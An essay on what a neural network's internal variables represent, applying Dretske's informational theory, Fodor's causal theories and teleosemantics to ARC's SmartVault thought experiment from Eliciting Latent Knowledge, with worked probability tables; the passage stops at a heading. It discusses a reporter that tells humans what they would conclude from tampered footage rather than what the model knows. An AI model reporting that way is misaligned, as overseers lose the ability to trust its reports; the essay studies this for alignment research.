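# What a neural network's internal variables represent: informational and teleosemantic theories of content

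## Does the activation stand for the diamond or for its camera image?

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a forecast. Researchers often describe patterns in these numbers as being about things outside the machine, such as dogs or the French language. A theory of content says what would make such a description correct. Philosophers developed most existing theories for human and animal minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces the question with the thought that blossoms are forming, and asks why it is about that and not about the sun shining, or about nothing at all. One family of answers, teleosemantics, appeals to functions, which are roughly what the mechanisms that produce or use a state are for.

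The question matters in practice because a neural network may carry information that its output doesn't show. People who want to read that information from the network's internals need to know what those internals represent.

### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a thought experiment about this difficulty. A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The actuators are too complicated for a human to operate, so a machine operates them. The machine's core is a predictor, a network that takes in recent camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. Humans grade the predicted footage (or a second model predicts their grades), and a search procedure picks the actions with the best-looking result.

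The footage can show a diamond even when the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might replace the stone with a fake or tamper with the camera, and a good predictor forecasts the footage correctly in those cases too. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in its internal computation, even though it isn't visible in the footage.

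Developers add a reporter, a second output head that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and humans can tell exactly what happened, and hope that its answers stay honest in scenes that no human can follow.

Two very different reporters pass this training. The ARC report assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables and dependencies from which one can calculate how likely some facts are given others. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net has a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. One reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among these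 points and sets the human's variable to match. The other, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a human would conclude from them. The two give the same answers on the easy scenes, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool a human. If the human who labels the training scenes makes a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake.

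Better feedback alone can't rule out the human simulator. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may still often work, but the theorem is a reason to look at the internals, and researchers have started to build reporters of a sort. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models that answer plain-language questions about another model's internal states, and finds that further training on those states can give the answering models blind spots for particular concepts.

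### What "translate" takes for granted

A translation of a Hungarian sentence can be right or wrong because the sentence already means something, and the same is true of the direct translator's reading of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine a direct translator that checks whether the 38th and 187th variables of the predictor's net are equal, and they add that this works only if those variables represent what the translator takes them to represent. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") makes this assumption explicit, stating that both nets reflect some underlying reality and that there is a way to map between them. In the announcement of its report, ARC names learning this map as the core difficulty.

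The example with the points in space makes the map look easier to define than it is, because the predictor's variables come with English descriptions, while a real network's variables are unlabeled numbers. Suppose one of these numbers is high whenever the camera image shows a diamond, and a diamond is nearly always there when the image shows one. Should a faithful translator render a high value as "the diamond is there" or as "the image shows a diamond"? If the second is right, an honest translation of that number doesn't help the vault's owner, who can already see the image.

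More recent descriptions of the problem tend to neglect this point. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes internal features that "track ground truth", but a feature can track the truth in most cases without being about it. In Friedl and colleagues' formal definition, every variable in the environment has a unique name, a question picks out one variable by that name, and the agent's beliefs are a causal model of the world. This is a sensible way to get a theorem, but it assumes from the start what the beliefs are about.

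Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of what a model "knows", and they list informal signs instead. One sign is that some feature of the computation correlates robustly with the fact in question and that this correlation lowers the model's loss. This comes close to a theory of content that combines covariation and function, although they offer it only as strong evidence in clear cases.

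### Activations, vehicles and contents

For any given input, each layer of a network holds a list of numbers. A place in the list is a unit, the number in that place is the unit's activation, and the whole list is the activation vector. A layer with 1,000 units therefore assigns every input a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the layer's activation space. A direction in this space is a set of weights, one per unit. To find how far an activation vector h = (h₁, …, hₙ) reaches along a direction w = (w₁, …, wₙ) of unit length, one computes

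w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Interpretability researchers care about the general case because the pattern that goes with diamonds may be spread over hundreds of units that each look uninteresting alone. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a network often matches a high-level algorithm only after a change of coordinates, such as a rotation of the activation space, so the items that carry the meaning can be quite abstract.

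Philosophers call the physical or computational thing that has content a vehicle. In a neural network, this could be a unit, a direction or a whole activation vector. The content is what the vehicle is about, and so what would have to be true for the vehicle to be correct. According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, beliefs, maps and sentences are alike in that each divides the possibilities into those that make it true and those that don't. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse in practice, since people name a vehicle after its supposed content ("the diamond neuron") and then act as if they had shown that the vehicle has that content.

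A state misrepresents when its content doesn't fit the facts. In an example from an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is some state of the person's brain, and its content is *cat*. The paper is the target, the entry's term for what the state is aimed at on this occasion. The state is wrong because its content doesn't apply to its target. Many philosophers hold that a state that could never be wrong in this way wouldn't be a representation.

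Suppose the pedestal in the vault is empty, but a fake camera feed shows a diamond on it and a unit fires. The firing is the same whichever content we assign to it, but whether it is an error depends on that content. If the content is that the diamond is there, the unit misrepresents. If the content is that the image shows a diamond, the unit is correct, and anyone who reads it as a statement about the diamond is mistaken.

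### Three questions in one

"This unit represents the diamond" answers three questions at once, and they need separate treatment.

One question is whether the unit's state represents anything. Many states of a machine vary with things outside it without being about them. A processor runs hotter on summer afternoons, for example, but its temperature doesn't represent the weather. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how several sciences use the word "representation", reserves the neutral term "internal state" for anything researchers measure before they have decided whether it represents something. *ELK Thought Dump*, a contribution to the debate about the ARC report, likens the predictor to the hypotheses in formal theories of induction, which are black boxes that yield predictions but can't be inspected. If the predictor were only a black box of this kind, there would be nothing in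 it to translate.

A theory of content also has to say which link in the causal chain a state is about. Light from the diamond passes through a lens and falls on a sensor, where it produces a charge. The camera converts the charge into pixel values, the network's early layers compute edges and shapes, and a unit in a later layer fires. If the unit correlates with the diamond, then in ordinary conditions it also correlates with the light, the charge and the pixels. The links near the network's input are proximal, and the diamond is distal. The distality problem is to explain why a state is about the distal object rather than a proximal link. Human vision somehow does represent distal objects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object at a distance, not a stream of light, since otherwise they wouldn't try to sit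 on it.

Even once we know which link in the causal chain the state represents, we still have to determine which property the state attributes to it. The standard example in philosophy is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. These are mostly flies, and flies are food. The state in the frog's brain could mean *small, dark, moving thing*, *fly* or *food*. All of these are properties of the same object at the same distance, so solving the distality problem wouldn't determine which one the state means.

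The vault story mixes the questions about link and property. A thief who plays old footage into the feed breaks the causal chain between pedestal and pixels, but a thief who leaves a glass copy does not, because the camera still faithfully records light from an object on the pedestal. A state with the content *there is a diamond-shaped stone on the pedestal* is false in the first case, where the pedestal is bare, and true in the second. Christiano and colleagues mix the same questions when they list ways in which footage of happy humans could mislead. The data may not come from the camera, the photodetectors may fail, or the camera may point at a moving picture. The camera may also work properly but record automata, or actors who only look happy.

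### A network with two units

A small example separates the question about the link from the question about the property. In this example, nobody leaves a glass copy of the diamond in the vault. The network receives the camera feed and a log of events in the building (doors, alarms, cables). Only three situations ever occur. Two of the network's units matter, and each either fires or stays silent.

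| Situation | Share of cases | Diamond there? | Image shows a diamond? | Camera unit | Diamond unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in place, genuine feed | 90% | yes | yes | fires | fires |
| Diamond gone, image shows an empty pedestal | 9% | no | no | silent | silent |
| Diamond gone, fake feed shows it in place | 1% | no | yes | fires | silent |
| **Share of cases in which the unit fires** | | | | **91%** | **90%** |

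The camera unit fires exactly when the image shows a diamond, and the diamond unit fires exactly when the diamond is there. They differ in one case out of a hundred, when the diamond is gone but the image is the same as if it were there. The difference between the units therefore has to come from the log. The vault's owner may also have the log but be unable to make sense of it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser distance readings to a human, who receives every data point but can't interpret any of them.

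A reporter that answers "Is the diamond there?" from the camera unit is a simple human simulator, since it gives the answer a person watching the screen would give. A reporter that answers from the diamond unit is always right. If the developers leave the fake feeds out of the training data because no human could label them confidently, the two reporters never disagree in training.

The units are named only for when they fire, and the table alone doesn't settle what either one represents. One could hold that the camera unit represents the diamond and is wrong in 1% of cases. One could also hold that the diamond unit is about the network's inputs, since it fires exactly when both the image shows a diamond and the log has no trace of a fake feed. That combination matches the unit's firing as well as the diamond does.

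Covariation theories would still use the table to assign each unit the condition that its firing correlates with most closely or carries the most information about. Causal theories base a unit's content on what makes it fire. In their crudest version, a state represents whatever causes it, so the camera unit's response to a fake feed can't count as an error, because the fake feed is one more thing the unit represents. Teleosemantic theories "tie content to function" (*The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026). On such a theory, if training kept the camera unit because its firing correlated with the diamond, the unit represents the diamond, and its response to the fake feed is an error.

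## Content as covariation

The most direct way to find out what the two units represent is to look at what their firing goes along with. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known theory of this kind in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He started from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much information passes through a channel on average, and adapted it to single signals, such as one reading of a fuel gauge. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition: a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

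P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading, together with k, makes that certain and k alone does not. The dependence also has to be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of its own room but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading doesn't depend on the neighbour's room.

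### A probability of 1

When the camera unit fires, the image shows a diamond with probability 1, and the diamond is there with probability 0.90/0.91, or 0.989. So on Dretske's definition, its firing carries the information that the image shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is there. The diamond unit's firing makes both certain, so it carries both pieces of information.

A signal normally carries several pieces of information at once. Dretske's xerox principle is that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Dretske calls the information about the button "nested" in the information about the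 ringing. In the vault, if every link between the diamond and a unit were perfectly reliable, the unit would carry information about the diamond, the light, the charge and the pixels all at once, and the distality problem would return. Dretske narrows the candidates by requiring, roughly, that the content be logically stronger than anything else the state makes certain, as Roche and Sober summarise it in *Disjunction and Distality*. For the diamond unit, that content would be the whole first row of the table, in which the diamond is in place, the image shows it and the feed is genuine.

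Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F (at 0.91) and the information that s is G (also at 0.91) without carrying the information that s is both. The xerox principle would fail too, because the probability across a chain can fall below 0.9 even when each link has a probability of 0.91. Dretske also wants information to be able to yield knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it's red just from the proportions.

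A drawback of this account is that informational content can't be false. For the camera unit to be wrong about the diamond, it would have to fire, with the content that the diamond is there, when the diamond isn't there. But if such cases have any probability, the probability of the diamond given the firing is below 1, and the unit doesn't have that content. A fake feed therefore stops the unit from carrying the information that the diamond is there, rather than causing it to make a mistake.

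Dretske accepts this for information, and remarks that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs can be false, so he needs something else for them. In the 1981 theory, a belief's content is the information that learning shaped a brain structure to carry, and a child who has learned the concept *bird* and then calls an airplane a bird misrepresents it. (From 1986 he relied on functions.)

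Critics also found the requirement unrealistic. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, called it a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, points out that children sometimes ring a doorbell and run away, so the ringing doesn't make a visitor certain. Dretske's defence is that we always calculate such probabilities against a background we hold fixed, which he calls the channel conditions. The spring in a gauge could suddenly go soft, but we set the probability of this to 0 when we ask what we can learn from the gauge.

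He admits that the choice of background is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. In the vault example, this choice determines whether the camera unit carries the information that the diamond is there. It does if we treat fake feeds as breakdowns of the channel, but not if we treat them as live possibilities. The vault's owner presumably cares a great deal about burglars, but it would be odd for the unit's content to depend on the owner's worries.

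### From certainty to degrees

Later theories drop the requirement of certainty. Scarantino notes that Dretske's definition runs together two ways in which a signal can support a hypothesis: it can raise the hypothesis's probability, and it can leave it with a high probability. These come apart when a signal raises the probability of something rare that stays unlikely. Scarantino measures the raising in bits, as

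log₂ [P(s | r) / P(s)].

Raising a probability is far too easy to count as representing, though. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, observe that activity in our photoreceptors raises the probability that photons are hitting the retina, but also that it is sunny and that the shops are open. Several theorists therefore make content a competition. Chris Eliasmith holds that a neural state is about whichever causally related events have the "highest statistical dependence with the neural states under all stimulus conditions". Marius Usher (2001) gives two conditions for an internal state R to represent S:

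- P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every rival candidate S′
- P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every rival internal state R′

So S must be the thing that makes R most likely, and R must be the state that makes S most likely. The diamond unit meets both conditions for the diamond. It fires with probability 1 when the diamond is there, compared with 0.989 when the image shows one, and its firing makes the diamond more probable than the camera unit's firing does.

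The camera unit fires with probability 1 given the image and with probability 1 given the diamond, and on Scarantino's measure its firing supports each by 0.14 bits. Usher requires a strict inequality, so the unit represents neither. If we allow ties, it represents the image, because the diamond unit is a better sign of the diamond.

Roche and Sober point out that people use the name "mutual information" both for this logarithm and for its average over all combinations of states, which is the standard usage in information theory. The average takes the unit's silence into account as well as its firing, and it separates the candidates more cleanly. To calculate it, start with entropy, the average uncertainty about a condition. For a yes-or-no condition with probability p, this is

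H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The mutual information is the entropy of the condition minus the average entropy that remains once we know whether the unit fires. The image shows a diamond in 91% of cases, which gives an entropy of 0.44 bits. Knowing whether the camera unit fires removes all of it, so the unit's mutual information with the image condition is 0.44 bits. The diamond is actually there in 90% of cases, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. No uncertainty about the diamond remains if the camera unit is silent, and 0.087 bits remain if it fires. The unit fires in 91% of cases, so its mutual information with the diamond is 0.469 − 0.91 × 0.087 = 0.39 bits.

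| Mutual information, in bits | With the image | With the diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera unit | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Diamond unit | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Camera unit, no fake feeds | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Diamond unit, no fake feeds | 0.47 | 0.47 |

When the cases include fake feeds, each unit gets the content its name suggests. The lower half of the table leaves them out, and the diamond is present in 90% of cases and absent in 10%. The two units then always fire together and the image always matches the pedestal, so covariation no longer distinguishes the candidate contents. Developers who leave out the scenes that no human can label are in the same position, and a linear probe doesn't help them because it also measures covariation.

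A covariation theorist can reply that what matters is how the unit would respond to fake feeds, whether or not anyone has shown it one. Eliasmith's phrase "all stimulus conditions" suggests this. The reply works in the example, because any share of fake feeds above zero gives the same ranking as the upper half of the table. But there is no obvious place to stop adding conditions. If they include a thief who fakes the feed and also wipes the log, the diamond unit fires with no diamond there, and it now best tracks the combination of a diamond in the image and a clean log. As the list of conditions becomes more thorough, the contents move closer to the network's input.

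In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms includes every possible state of the world in a signal's informational content, rather than picking one. The content is a vector that lists how much the signal changes each state's probability, measured by the same logarithm that Scarantino uses. With the three situations in the order diamond in place, empty pedestal, fake feed, the camera unit's firing has the content (0.14, −∞, 0.14), where −∞ marks a situation that the firing rules out. The diamond unit's firing has the content (0.15, −∞, −∞). Scarantino's account of content is similar but also includes the resulting probabilities, which show that the fake feed is still very unlikely after the camera unit fires.

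The vector preserves all the statistics, but it doesn't specify when the firing would be correct. If we take the content to be that one of the situations the firing doesn't rule out is actual, then the camera unit's content is *diamond or fake feed*. A unit with that content is never wrong, because it never fires in a situation that its firing rules out.

### Bees that are mostly flies

Artiga and Sebastián raise four objections to theories that rely on statistical dependence alone, and aim them mainly at Usher, Eliasmith and the philosopher Robert Rupert. One is that these theories allow for errors, but not for errors that are more common than successes. The drone fly is harmless but looks like a honeybee, so predators leave it alone. Suppose a predator's internal state occurs in 60% of encounters with either insect, and 60% of the insects are flies. Intuitively, the state means *bee* and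 the predator is usually wrong. But bees don't make the state more likely than flies do, so *bee* fails Usher's first condition. When mimics are common, predators can also benefit from attacking anything that looks like a bee, and real bees may then evolve to look less like bees. Flies would then trigger the state more reliably than bees, and Usher's comparison would favour *drone fly*.

Artiga and Sebastián add that content shouldn't depend on how common things are. Killing some bees, for example, shouldn't change what an animal's state means. This objection doesn't apply to Usher's first condition, since P(R | S) doesn't depend on how common S is, and the problem in their numerical example comes entirely from the tie. The objection does apply to averaged mutual information. When we removed the fake feeds, the camera unit's information about the image rose from 0.44 to 0.47 bits, though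 the unit tracked the image perfectly before and after.

Rupert seems willing to accept the odd result. He discusses females that choose mates using a state that correlates better with males of another species, and suggests that the state may represent those males. Artiga and Sebastián answer that the behaviour would then make no sense, because a predator would have no reason to avoid an insect that it represents as a harmless fly. I think this answer has to count for a lot if content is to explain behaviour at all, but it relies on what the animal does with the state, which is something besides covariation.

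Another objection is that these theories allow each state only one content and each content only one state. Some pairs of colours differ physically but produce the same response in the eye. If one of them triggers a brain state slightly more often than the other, only that one can be its content, though it seems more natural to say that the state represents both. Conversely, vision and hearing may both represent the path of a moving object, but on Usher's theory only the state that makes the path more probable represents it. The same problem arises in the vault example. If ties are allowed, the camera unit fails to represent the diamond only because the diamond unit is a better detector, and without that unit it would pass both tests. A trained network may well have many units that respond to roughly the same thing.

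Rupert suggests that a state has an either-or content when two kinds of thing trigger it about equally often and much more often than anything else does. But the statistics can be identical for a predator that keeps mistaking flies for bees. The predator's state is wrong about the flies rather than ambiguous between flies and bees.

### Why the nearest cause wins

The objection that matters most for the vault is about distality. Artiga and Sebastián consider a brain area that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. If its activity correlates well with faces, it will normally correlate even better with the earlier activity in the visual system that triggers it, so a theory based on the best correlation implies that the area represents this earlier activity instead of faces. *Information and Metacognition* applies the objection to a state that represents a red moving object and that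 the brain builds from separate states for colour and motion. The combined state correlates at least as well with the motion state as with the object, so the theory can't distinguish a representation of the world from a representation of another representation.

Roche and Sober complain that Artiga and Sebastián only assert that nearer causes correlate better, and they supply a proof. The idea is easy to see in the vault. Suppose that the diamond affects a unit only through the image, so that once we know what the image shows, the diamond makes no further difference to whether the unit fires. Then

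P(fires | diamond) = P(image | diamond) × P(fires | image) + P(no image | diamond) × P(fires | no image),

where "image" is short for "the image shows a diamond". The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(fires | image) and the smaller number P(fires | no image). It can't exceed P(fires | image), and it falls below it as soon as the camera sometimes misses a diamond that is there. In the running example the camera never misses one, which is why the camera unit ended in a tie. Add a few cases with a cap on the lens, and the image wins outright.

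Ranking the candidates by P(S | R) instead can favour the distal cause, but it also favours either-or content, because "the diamond is there or the feed is fake" is always at least as probable as "the diamond is there". With that content, the unit can't err. Roche and Sober examine eight basic probabilistic theories and 240 combinations of them, and none avoids both problems. They do find a formula with squared probabilities that passes their two minimal tests. They call it strange-looking, and it fails a slightly stronger test, but they take its existence as a reason to keep looking.

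A shorter argument applies to the many artificial networks that are feedforward, meaning that activations pass from input to output without loops. In these networks, the input determines every activation. So for any unit there is a set of inputs on which it fires, and the condition *the input belongs to this set* correlates perfectly with the unit's firing. The presence of a diamond can correlate equally well, as it does for the diamond unit, but never better.

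The obvious solution is to restrict the list of candidates. Rupert admits only natural kinds, meaning the kinds that successful science finds useful. Presumably diamonds qualify and images of diamonds don't, so the camera unit would represent the diamond, and its response to a fake feed would be an error. But then no unit could represent an image, which seems wrong for a network that processes images. Artiga and Sebastián add that light and neural activity might also be natural kinds, in which case the nearer causes would still be candidates. Eliasmith excludes anything that the system's own computations connect to the state. This rules out the earlier layers of a network but not the light in front of the lens, and it wrongly prevents a state from ever representing another internal state.

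Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, still defends the view that a state's content is whatever it shares the most mutual information with, and argues that parts of neuroscience already use this view. But he limits the candidates by function, meaning what a part contributes to a capacity of the whole system, such as recognising faces. That may be the right fix, but it means covariation alone doesn't determine content.

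### Information beyond the sensors

Artiga and Sebastián's remaining objection is that covariation doesn't explain why a state represents anything at all. Nearly everything carries information about its causes and effects, but very few things are representations. They allow that a theory could fix this by adding functions or other conditions, but it would then no longer be purely informational.

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, try to draw the line within information theory. A digital camera's memory matches the scene in front of it very closely, but they deny that it represents the scene, because its sensors fully determine its contents. They count only the information that internal states M share with the environment E beyond what the sensors S already provide:

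R = I(E : M | S).

This is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once we know the sensor readings, minus what remains once we also know the internal states.

To test the measure, Marstaller and colleagues evolved small networks that steer an agent along the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid. Blocks fall diagonally, and the agent has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors have a blind spot in the middle, so most sensor patterns don't reveal a block's size, and the agent has to combine readings from different moments. Each network had 16 nodes, ten of them internal, and was either an artificial neural network or a "Markov brain" built from logic gates. They ran 200 lineages of each type for 10,000 generations.

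On average, both performance and R rose over the generations in both types. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brains ended up perfect, while the best neural networks got 77 of 80 trials right. Among the final Markov brains, those with a higher R performed better (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the final neural networks showed no such relation (−0.10, consistent with chance). Marstaller and colleagues suspect that their neural networks had more difficulty storing information, but the missing correlation still weakens the evidence that R measures something useful to a neural network. The Markov brains' behaviour did come to depend less on the current sensor readings, and in both types R was higher for the state of the world two steps earlier than for the current one, so R does at least pick up memory.

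In the vault, where the sensor reading is the camera image, the camera unit scores 0 bits because the image determines whether it fires. The diamond unit scores 0.08 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the diamond that the image leaves. The score is useful to the owner because it measures how much information the network adds to the image.

However, the result depends on what counts as a sensor. The diamond unit's advantage comes from the log, so if the log also counts as a sensor reading, the unit's score drops to 0. If the whole input counts, every unit in a feedforward network scores 0, and even a unit that reliably detects faces in the current photograph would represent nothing.

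The measure also doesn't determine what a state represents. Marstaller and colleagues chose four features of the world to test for, such as the size of the block and its direction, and acknowledge that the choice reflects their own view of what matters. Given the image, the diamond unit shares 0.08 bits with the presence of the diamond and the same amount with the presence of a fake feed. A processor's temperature carries information about the weather that the vault's camera doesn't provide, so it would also get a positive score if we counted it among the internal states. We exclude it because we have already decided which states belong to the system's information processing.

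Marstaller and colleagues say that representations, unlike sensor readings, can misrepresent. But R is an average over all of a network's states, so it doesn't set a condition that any single activation could fail to meet. If the camera unit fires when the feed is fake, R doesn't determine whether that activation is a misrepresentation.

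## Content as cause, and the problem of error

Causal theories, unlike covariation theories, give a special place to the things that actually make a unit fire. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper prompted much of the later work on these theories, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when she has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks like both twins, so resemblance can't be the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the answer seems to be that Judy helped, in the right way, to produce the photograph.

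The philosopher Jerry Fodor stated the simplest theory of this kind in 1987, mainly to improve on it, and called it the crude causal theory. According to this theory, a single occurrence of a state is about whatever caused it, and the state in general is about the property whose instances reliably cause it. Robert Cummins (1989) examines the theory in *Covariance II*.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

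A 2016 experiment shows how looking for causes can add to what correlations reveal. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow, or just a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Their explanation method hides parts of a picture and records how the output changes. For a husky that the classifier had called a wolf, the method picked out the snow. They also showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations, and three did afterwards.

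Wolves and snow always appear together in the training pictures, so correlations there can't determine which of them the "wolf" output is about. The crude causal theory can distinguish them because wolves and snow aren't links in a single causal chain. If we paint out the wolf and leave the snow, the output should stay the same, which makes snow the cause and therefore the content. The classifier is then right about the husky in the snow, and the people who named its output "wolf" made the mistake. That is a fair description of the state, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who needed to detect wolves.

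Later research found that such cases are common. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) collects many examples of "shortcuts", rules that do well on standard tests and fail under harder conditions. But *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that networks whose outputs rely on the background often carry good information about the object too in their internal states. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures in which the background no longer predicted the object, made the networks much less dependent on the background. So a unit inside a classifier may respond to wolves even if the output responds to snow. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) attributes to Fodor a further condition, that a representation must itself help to cause the system's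 behaviour. A unit that responds to wolves would not meet this condition if the last layer gave it no weight.

### Diamond or fake feed

In the vault, the diamond and its image are links in one causal chain, so both cause the camera unit to fire. If the unit represents the diamond, then firing in response to a fake feed while the pedestal is empty should be an error. But fake feeds also reliably make the unit fire, so on the crude causal theory its content is *diamond or fake feed*, and the firing is correct. Cummins argues that, on this theory, any reason to think a state has misrepresented something is a better reason to think we have misdescribed its content. Fodor named this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a disjunction, or either-or statement.

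Cummins rejects the possible reply that mistakes are too irregular to count as reliable causes. He argues that we can always describe a mistake's circumstances in enough detail to make it reliable, and that some mistakes are systematic anyway. For example, someone may take every shrew for a mouse, just as the camera unit fires at every fake feed.

Stampe's solution was to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. In the vault, this might mean that the lights are on, the lens is clean and nobody is tampering with the feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several difficulties with this solution. The unit's content could equally be *diamond under normal conditions* rather than *diamond*. The unit might also mean *diamond* under normal conditions and *diamond or fake feed* under others, since nothing in the theory requires its content to stay the same. And even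 under normal conditions, the image still causes the unit to fire, so the distality problem remains.

Dretske proposed earlier that a learning period fixes the content. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which a child has finished learning a word, but this isn't a problem for networks, because developers know exactly when they froze the weights. Fodor's other objection still applies. If the developers had shown the network a fake feed on the last day of training, the camera unit would have fired, so the training fits *diamond or fake feed* as well as it fits *diamond*. A human labeller would probably have been fooled too and marked the scene "diamond". Saying that the developers wanted the unit to learn *diamond* doesn't help, because the unit's content would then come from their intentions, which already have content.

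### Which connection depends on which

Many philosophers appeal to functions at this point, but Fodor tried to solve the problem with causes alone. His idea is that mistakes depend on correct uses. Foxes trigger someone's dog-state only because they look like dogs, and dogs trigger it. If dogs stopped triggering the state, foxes would stop as well. If the person learned to recognise foxes, however, dogs would go on triggering it. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a state R means X if

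1. it is a law that Xs cause R,
2. anything else that causes R does so only because Xs do, and Xs don't cause R because of these other things, and
3. this dependence holds at the present moment, however R came to have its causes.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes them salivate only because food did so first, but salivation isn't a thought about food.

To apply the theory to the camera unit, we need to break each of three connections and see which others remain.

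| Link cut | Do diamonds still trigger the unit? | Do fake feeds? | Do diamond images? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond to image (someone caps the lens) | no | yes | yes |
| Fake feed to image (the owner secures the cable) | yes | no | yes |
| Image to unit (someone changes the weights) | no | no | no |

For the unit to mean *diamond*, the effect of fake feeds has to depend on the effect of diamonds, but not the reverse. When someone caps the lens, diamonds stop triggering the unit but fake feeds don't. Changing the weights stops both, but then the dependence runs both ways. Cummins finds the same pattern with mice and shrews. To get the asymmetry, we have to cut the link from appearance to state when we suppose that mice don't cause the state, and the link from animal to appearance when we suppose that shrews don't. He admits he has no decisive argument against using two different rules,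 but he doubts that a theory that needs them explains why the state means *mouse*.

Comparing diamonds with images needs no such manoeuvre. If images stopped triggering the camera unit, diamonds would stop too, because they trigger it only through images. If diamonds stopped triggering it because the lens was capped, images would still trigger it. The effect of diamonds therefore depends asymmetrically on the effect of images, and the theory implies that the camera unit means *the image shows a diamond*. Its response to a fake feed is then correct. The diamond unit has the same problem, since diamonds trigger it only through an image combined with a clean log, and the same argument applies with that combination in place of the image.

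### Fodor's reply, and a fixed input format

Fodor answers this difficulty in *A Theory of Content* (1990), arguing roughly that cows don't have to act on us through any particular appearance. We can see a cow from any angle, hear it, smell it or infer from tracks that it was there, so its power to trigger the state doesn't depend on any one of these. Fodor also rejects the possibility that the state means the whole list of appearances. The list has no end, since almost anything can be evidence of a cow to someone with suitable background beliefs, and he doesn't think a basic mental symbol can mean an open-ended list.

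Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge Fodor's reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that appealing to the many ways dogs appear may only replace one problem with another. If the look of a dog stops triggering the state, its bark still can, and if dogs stop looking and sounding as they do, the old looks and sounds can still trigger it. Then there is no basic connection on which all the others depend, and the theory gives the state no content.

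The reply is weak for a frozen image classifier, whether or not it works for people. Suppose the network accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each value. There are 256^150,528 such images, an enormous but finite number. The unit's list of appearances is the set of images on which it fires, and this list is complete once the developers freeze the weights. The set already correlated with the unit's firing at least as well as the diamond could. A diamond can make the unit fire only by producing an image in this set, so the set passes the same test as the image did in the table.

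A defender of Fodor could say that the members of the set have nothing in common except that diamonds tend to produce them. But researchers can usually make a classifier mistake a picture of something else for a chosen object by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Pictures altered in this way to make the unit fire also belong to the set, and no diamond produced them.

This argument may prove too much, because human sense receptors presumably also have only finitely many distinguishable states. A better contrast is that people keep learning new ways to recognise cows, while a frozen classifier does not. But Fodor's third condition restricts the test to the present, so he cannot easily appeal to what someone would learn later.

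### Electrodes, glass and shrews

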